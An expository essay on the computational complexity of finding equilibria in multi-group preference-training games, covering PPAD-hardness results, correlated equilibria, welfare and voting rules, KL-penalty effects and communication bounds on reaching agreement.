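Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. The complexity class PPAD describes search problems of this kind. They can be stated as a search in a directed graph where every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops. A short program computes the next and previous node for any given node. Given the start of one path, the task is to find any other endpoint. One must exist because the graph is finite, so the path has to end. But if each node's name is 100 bits long, the graph can have more than 10^30 nodes, and nobody knows a general method that is much better than following the arrows.

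*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic Lemke–Howson algorithm to turn a two-player game into a graph. At an equilibrium, every response is either unused or a best reply. The algorithm lets one chosen response break this condition. Except in special cases with ties, the points where all the other responses satisfy it form paths. One path, which can be exponentially long, runs from an artificial point where neither player plays anything to an equilibrium.

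A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it. Papers by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and by Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Even if a small error ε is allowed, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both the game's size and 1/ε unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. If ε is a fixed constant, the problem gets easier, but the best possible running time still appears to be roughly m^(log m), where m is the number of actions per player, and this grows faster than any polynomial.

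This hardness applies to the game in which each group trains its own policy and judges it by its own preference model. Any two-player game can be rewritten in this form:

1. Turn the first player's options into one set of responses and the second player's options into another.
2. Let group 1 prefer every response in the first set to every response in the second, with win rates between 60% and 100% that encode the first player's payoffs. Make it indifferent within each set.
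3. Do the reverse for group 2.

Each group then always does better with a response from its own set, so the contest between the sets reproduces the original game. The construction works only if the win rates can't be derived from a single score for each response. If each group's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, its highest-scoring response does best against every opponent, so without a penalty the equilibrium is easy to find because each group just trains for that response.

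A developer usually wants a good equilibrium, which is harder to find than an arbitrary one. Suppose two groups each submit one of two drafts, and the model refuses if the submissions differ. The first draft is worth 0.7 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority, the second is worth 0.4 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority, and a refusal is worth 0 to both. Agreement on either draft is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each group submits its preferred draft 64% of the time, so the submissions often differ and each group gets only about 0.25 on average. All three equilibria are easy to list in this game, but finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in general, even with two players. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and most computer scientists believe that they have no polynomial-time algorithm.

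A more modest goal is to avoid unstable equilibria. Apart from special cases, each equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. In the example, the two agreements have index +1 and the clashing equilibrium has index −1. Kontogiannis and colleagues note that only equilibria with index +1 can be stable under a broad family of learning rules, and they prove that finding one is PPADS-complete. PPADS contains PPAD, so even this limited selection is at least as hard as finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

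### Which games with more players stay easy

With three players, a constant total payoff no longer makes equilibria easy to compute. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes three-player zero-sum games as probably PPAD-hard, and the hardness of two-player general-sum games gives a short proof. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and receives minus the other two players' total payoff. Adding the bystander doesn't change the other players' equilibria.

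Equilibria stay easy to compute when a game consists of separate contests between pairs of players and each contest has a constant total payoff. *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) reports that a linear program finds an equilibrium in such games. This works because the total payoff is still constant and each maximum in the gap formula is still convex (bowl-shaped). The maxima are convex because a player's payoff is a sum over opponents, with no products between different opponents' policies.

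MNPO with averaged win rates meets this condition. With n players, the contest between players i and j adds P(πᵢ ≻ πⱼ)/(n − 1) to one payoff and P(πⱼ ≻ πᵢ)/(n − 1) to the other, and these sum to 1/(n − 1). The gap stays convex with the KL penalty, which only adds another convex term. The more general definition of MNPO, in which a preference model compares one response with a whole group, doesn't meet the condition. A developer doesn't need the larger program for the averaged game, because the NLHF policy is already an equilibrium of that game.

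If the pairwise contests can have any payoffs, the problem becomes hard again. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by Aviad Rubinstein that solving such games is PPAD-complete, even if the answer may be wrong by some fixed constant. This holds even when each player has two options and interacts with only three others. The theorem concerns games with a growing number of players, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for five groups with a few responses each.

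Equilibria are also hard to compute when coalitions oppose each other. Suppose two groups share one goal, two others have exactly the opposite goal, and every group chooses its own policy. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in June 2026 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when teams have only two members and the payoffs come from pairwise contests.

The difficulty comes from allies who choose separately. Suppose two allies score 1 if they submit the same response and 0 otherwise. They score 1 if both always submit A or both always submit C. But if each flips their own coin to choose between A and C, they score only 1/2 on average. A two-player zero-sum game doesn't have this problem, because averaging two of a player's plans gives the average of their results. If the allies could draw their responses jointly, each team would act as one player and the game would be easy to solve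 again.

| Game | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two players, constant total (NLHF) | Polynomial time |
| Many players, constant total in every pair (MNPO) | Polynomial time |
| Two players, any payoffs | PPAD-complete |
| Many players, pairwise contests with any payoffs | PPAD-complete, even within some constant |
| One team against a single opponent | CLS-complete at very high precision |
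| Two opposed teams of two or more | PPAD-complete |

CLS is a subclass of PPAD containing problems that an algorithm can solve by repeated small improvements, though perhaps very slowly. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding an equilibrium between two opposed teams remains hard if a constant error is acceptable. They also cite earlier work in which natural learning rules failed to converge for two teams of two players, and their theorem helps explain why.

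### Two ways around the (k + 1)-player game

In the (k + 1)-player game, players compete to produce a person's favorite response. If ties are broken at random, the payoffs sum to 1. But whether a response is the favorite depends on all the other responses together, so the game doesn't split into pairwise contests. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that no general result shows self-play converging to the game's equilibria when k is 2 or more. They do prove that if simple gradient training converges to a policy, that policy is a symmetric equilibrium.

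However, a developer wants the game's guarantee more than its equilibrium, and no-regret self-play provides that guarantee. In each round, the current policy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k samples from itself. By the same argument as before, a fixed rival's average win rate over T rounds is at most 1/(k + 1) + regret/T. So if the developer picks one of the T past policies at random and draws all k responses from it, the win rate against any rival is at least k/(k + 1) − regret/T. After about 1/ε² rounds, this bound is within ε of the full guarantee. However, the developer must store all the past policies, as with the averaged policy in NLHF.

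Cai and Zheng also found a way to train just one policy. They replace the k + 1 players with two, a model that draws k responses from a policy p and an opponent that draws one response from a policy q. If each person ranks the responses, the chance that the model satisfies someone who compares its responses with y is

1 − (1 − s)^k,

where s is the probability that p assigns to responses this person likes at least as much as y. This function is concave in p, so averaging two policies never does worse than the average of their results. The opponent's side is linear. The game is therefore a two-player zero-sum game with a single bowl-shaped gap, even though the model's k samples introduce products of probabilities.

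The two sides have different tasks, but one network can play both. If ties go to a random winner and both sides use the same policy, the model wins k/(k + 1) of the time, whatever the policy is. The gradients for the two sides are then exact opposites, so both sides make the same update. Cai and Zheng prove that COMAL's last policy converges to a solution if the starting policy uses the same responses as the solution. With random tie-breaking, these solutions are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the (k + 1)-player game. The result also covers noisy preferences, including mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, and opponents that draw several samples. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models.

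Solving the two-player problem directly can even give a better policy. In the three-response example with k = 2, the symmetric equilibrium answers A 80% of the time and C 20%, and its lowest win rate is 72%. If a person counts as satisfied when a sample is identical to the rival's response, maximizing the lowest win rate gives a policy that answers A 47% of the time, B 17% and C 36%, and raises the lowest win rate to 83%.

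### Correlated equilibrium

The usual way to avoid the hardness of Nash equilibrium is to let a mediator coordinate the players. The mediator draws one combination of responses from a known distribution z and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. For every player i, recommended response a and alternative a′, this means

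Σ z(a, b) · [uᵢ(a, b) − uᵢ(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where b runs over the other players' responses. The unknowns are the probabilities z, and the conditions are linear in them, so a linear program can find a solution. The program can also maximize total payoff, or the lowest payoff, over all correlated equilibria. With a Nash equilibrium, z would have to be a product of independent policies. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that this nonlinear condition is exactly what makes Nash equilibria hard to compute.

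In the two-draft game, the mediator can flip a fair coin to choose a draft and tell both groups to submit it. Neither gains by disobeying, since a mismatch leads to a refusal. Each gets 0.55 on average, compared with 0.25 in the clashing equilibrium.

But a mediator can't fix every bad equilibrium. In the mixture game, each group would disobey any recommendation except its own favorite, so both still get 0.5 instead of 0.55. The linear program has mⁿ unknowns for n players with m responses each, so ten groups with ten responses each would need ten billion unknowns. Faster methods exist for some large games with compact descriptions. No-regret learning avoids solving the program, because the record of joint play approaches a weaker form of correlated equilibrium.

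The problem becomes hard again if one player's choices limit another's, as when agents share a computing budget. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that finding a correlated equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, even with two players. Their basic construction gives the two players exactly opposed payoffs and requires the first player's overall mix of responses to match the second's. Call this shared mix h, and let B be the second player's payoff matrix. Adding the two players' obedience conditions cancels everything that depends on coordination and leaves

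hᵀBh ≥ hᵀBq for every alternative mix q.

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in which both players of a symmetric game use h. The constraint therefore brings back the problem of computing a Nash equilibrium, which correlation was supposed to avoid.

Decisions that unfold over several steps add another difficulty, because solving the last step first and then working backward can fail. Suppose that before the two-draft game, the majority can leave with a guaranteed payoff of 0.5. Staying looks better, because the coin flip is worth 0.55 on average. But if the majority learns the whole plan in advance and sees that the coin chose the minority's draft, it expects only 0.4 and leaves. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with this structure. In a Markov game, players act in a sequence of states, and their actions affect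 which state comes next.

One solution is to require that, at every step, a player expects about the same payoff whichever recommendation it receives. With S states, H steps, A actions and n players, the algorithm takes time proportional to S · (AH/ε)^O(n), up to a factor for the length of the numbers. The time is polynomial for a fixed number of players but grows exponentially as players are added. If the mediator draws recommendations independently in each state, the problem is PPAD-hard for many players, even with two steps. Earlier results show that in games without a fixed end, even weaker forms of correlated equilibrium are hard to find if recommendations may depend only on the current state.

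### Welfare rules and voting rules

For a fixed list of responses with known utilities, all the bargaining and welfare rules are easy to compute. The utilitarian rule picks the response with the highest average utility. Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky policies can be found by solving small linear programs. The Nash rule maximizes Σ wᵢ · log(uᵢ(π) − dᵢ), which is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

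When refusal is worth zero, it is also easy to check whether a policy is optimal under the Nash rule. Give each response the score

Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(y) / uᵢ(π).

The policy is optimal if no response scores above 1. In the three-response example with 60/40 weights, the Nash policy gives the groups 0.6 and 0.489. A scores 0.6/0.6 = 1, B scores 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, and C scores 0.4/0.489 ≈ 0.82, so the policy is optimal. If some response scores above 1, shifting a little probability toward it improves the policy. The scores act as a reward function that automatically gives more weight to groups that are doing badly.

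Blair and Larson use an algorithm of this kind for consensus statements. For n participants and m statements of up to L tokens, the algorithm takes time proportional to nmL + nm/ε. But m grows exponentially with L. With three choices per token, there are 81 four-token statements and about 7 × 10^23 fifty-token statements.

Voting over policies can be much harder, because a system that makes a sequence of decisions has exponentially many policies to vote on. Alamdari and colleagues study the plurality rule, which picks a policy that is ideal for the most people. They relate it to the hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. The points represent people, and a connection means that no policy is ideal for both. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 1/√n of the best possible count for n people, or roughly 1% for 10,000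 people.

Finding the policy that the most people approve is easier when the standard for approval is lower. If people approve any policy that they like at least as much as 37% of all policies, an efficient algorithm can find one that everyone approves, provided it can estimate volumes. This 37% is the rank that quantile fairness guarantees. If the threshold is above 87.5%, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. It is still not known how hard the Borda count over policies is to compute.

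Quantile fairness remains tractable. The algorithm guesses a rank, uses a linear program to check whether some policy reaches that rank for everyone, and raises or lowers the guess. For the hard voting rules, Alamdari and colleagues used integer programs with a few yes-or-no variables per person. This worked in simulations with up to ten people, so an NP-hard rule can still be practical for a small committee.

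Groups may also differ in how much they care about the future. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who share a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it costs each $1 million once and raises later earnings to $6 million a year each. Alice multiplies each year's value by 2/3 for every year of delay, and Bob by 1/3. Alice would expand at once, and Bob never would. Their total discounted payoff depends on how many years they wait:

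| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years, which requires the system to count. A policy based only on the current state can't do this. The best such policy is to expand with a fixed probability of about 19% each year, for a total of 13.68.

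Finding the best policy without a counter is NP-hard, but with a counter it takes polynomial time, as long as the discount rates are not extremely close together. This is because the most patient party's interests eventually outweigh everyone else's, so the algorithm can solve this long-run phase first and then work backward through the earlier steps. In this case, excluding policies with a counter lowers welfare and makes the computation harder.

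### What a strong penalty achieves

The penalty for leaving the reference model can make a general-sum game easy to solve if it is strong enough. Suppose each player pays τ · KL(πᵢ, μ). Its best reply then gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(uᵢ(y)/τ), where uᵢ(y) is the payoff from always answering y. With two players and payoffs between 0 and 1:

1. If the opponent moves a share s of its probability to other responses, each uᵢ(y) changes by at most s.
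2. The player's best reply then moves at most s/(2τ) of its own probability.
3. If τ is above 1/2, this is less than s. Any two starting points therefore get closer with every round of best replies, so there is only one equilibrium and repeated replies converge to it.

With τ = 1, the distance to the equilibrium at least halves each round. For n players, τ must exceed (n − 1)/2 in general, though a threshold of 1/2 is still enough if payoffs are averages over opponents. The symmetric two-player game has a unique equilibrium for any positive τ, so it needs no such threshold.

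The drawback is that the policy stays very close to the reference model. Training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). When τ = 1/2, this factor is about 7.4, so a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time can't rise above about 7%. In the earlier three-response example, when each group trains its own policy with a uniform reference model and τ = 1, the majority's policy answers A 44% of the time, B 33% and C 23%. Without the penalty, it would always answer A.

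A weaker penalty is sometimes enough to leave a single equilibrium. In the two-draft game, this happens whenever τ is above about 0.27, if the reference model picks each draft half the time. But the penalty removes the two good equilibria. Just above that value, the groups' submissions clash about half the time and each group gets about 0.27, half of what a coin-flipping mediator would give it.

A penalty weak enough to approximate the original game doesn't provide these benefits. At a penalized equilibrium, a player could still gain up to τ · log(1/μ(y)) in the original game by switching to response y. To keep this gain to at most ε with m equally likely responses, τ must be at most ε/log m, which is far below the threshold of 1/2. If repeated best replies always converged quickly with τ that small, they would solve PPAD-complete problems quickly.

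Gradually weakening the penalty doesn't avoid the hardness either. Kontogiannis and colleagues describe a classic procedure that starts from random play, where the equilibrium is unique, and tracks that equilibrium as players respond more and more strongly to payoffs. For almost every game, this leads to a Nash equilibrium with index +1, the kind they proved hard to find. So no implementation of the procedure can be fast on all games unless PPADS problems are easy.

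### Agreement among many people

Communication can be a bottleneck even when computation is free. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, including humans, who must agree on M objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about the state of the world. They exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, every pair's estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. In the worst case, any method needs at least a constant times

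M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however intelligent the agents are. For a natural class of methods in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, the bound rises to a constant times M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)). Here D is the number of possible states for the smallest task, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement. The number of messages it needs is at most a constant times

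M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where D is now the number of states for the largest task. So agreement is always possible, but the guarantee is of little practical use for large groups. Doubling N multiplies the second term by 128.

The lower bound is less severe than Nayebi's conclusion that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" might suggest. For 1,000 people, 10 objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 66 million bits, ignoring the constant. Computers can exchange that easily, but it would amount to about 66,000 yes-or-no answers per person. The bound becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents does, for example if every possible state has its own objective. In Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the work, the exponential slowdowns come from agents' limited computing power and from noisy messages.

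The result is a good argument for agreeing on a short list of objectives, as Nayebi recommends. It is less relevant to preference training, where people don't have to agree. A developer can ask each person a few questions and apply a welfare rule to the answers, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N rather than N². The result also concerns agents trying to reach the same estimate, whereas two groups could agree exactly on how much each values A and C and still want different answers.

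### What worst-case hardness means for training

A hardness theorem shows that, under standard conjectures, no fast algorithm can solve every game. The games that arise in training may be much easier. Finding the best weights for even a small neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers train very large ones. If a group's preferences follow scores, its favorite is the response with the highest score, and a game with two groups and ten candidate responses is small enough to solve by checking every combination.

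Even when an equilibrium is tractable in theory, that does not make training easy, because even Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) relies on neural networks that only approximate the updates in the theorems. Two-player constant-sum games have the advantage that every local minimum of the duality gap in the space of policies is also a global minimum.

Training is an algorithm, so the hardness theorems apply to it, and no update rule can converge quickly to an equilibrium in every general-sum game unless PPAD problems are easy. Any proof of fast convergence must therefore rely on some special feature, such as a strong penalty, pairwise constant-sum contests or payoffs that all rise together. Readers can check whether the groups in question plausibly have that feature. Without a proof, a developer can still train a new policy for each group against the other groups' final policies and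 measure how much the group gains. A large gain shows that training has not reached an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the new training run failed to find a better policy.

This hardness also matters when predicting the behavior of companies and users' agents that actually act separately. If no fast algorithm can find an equilibrium, the participants may not find one either, and their behavior may keep changing or settle into something else. Simulating how they learn could then be more informative than calculating the equilibrium they would reach with unlimited computing power.
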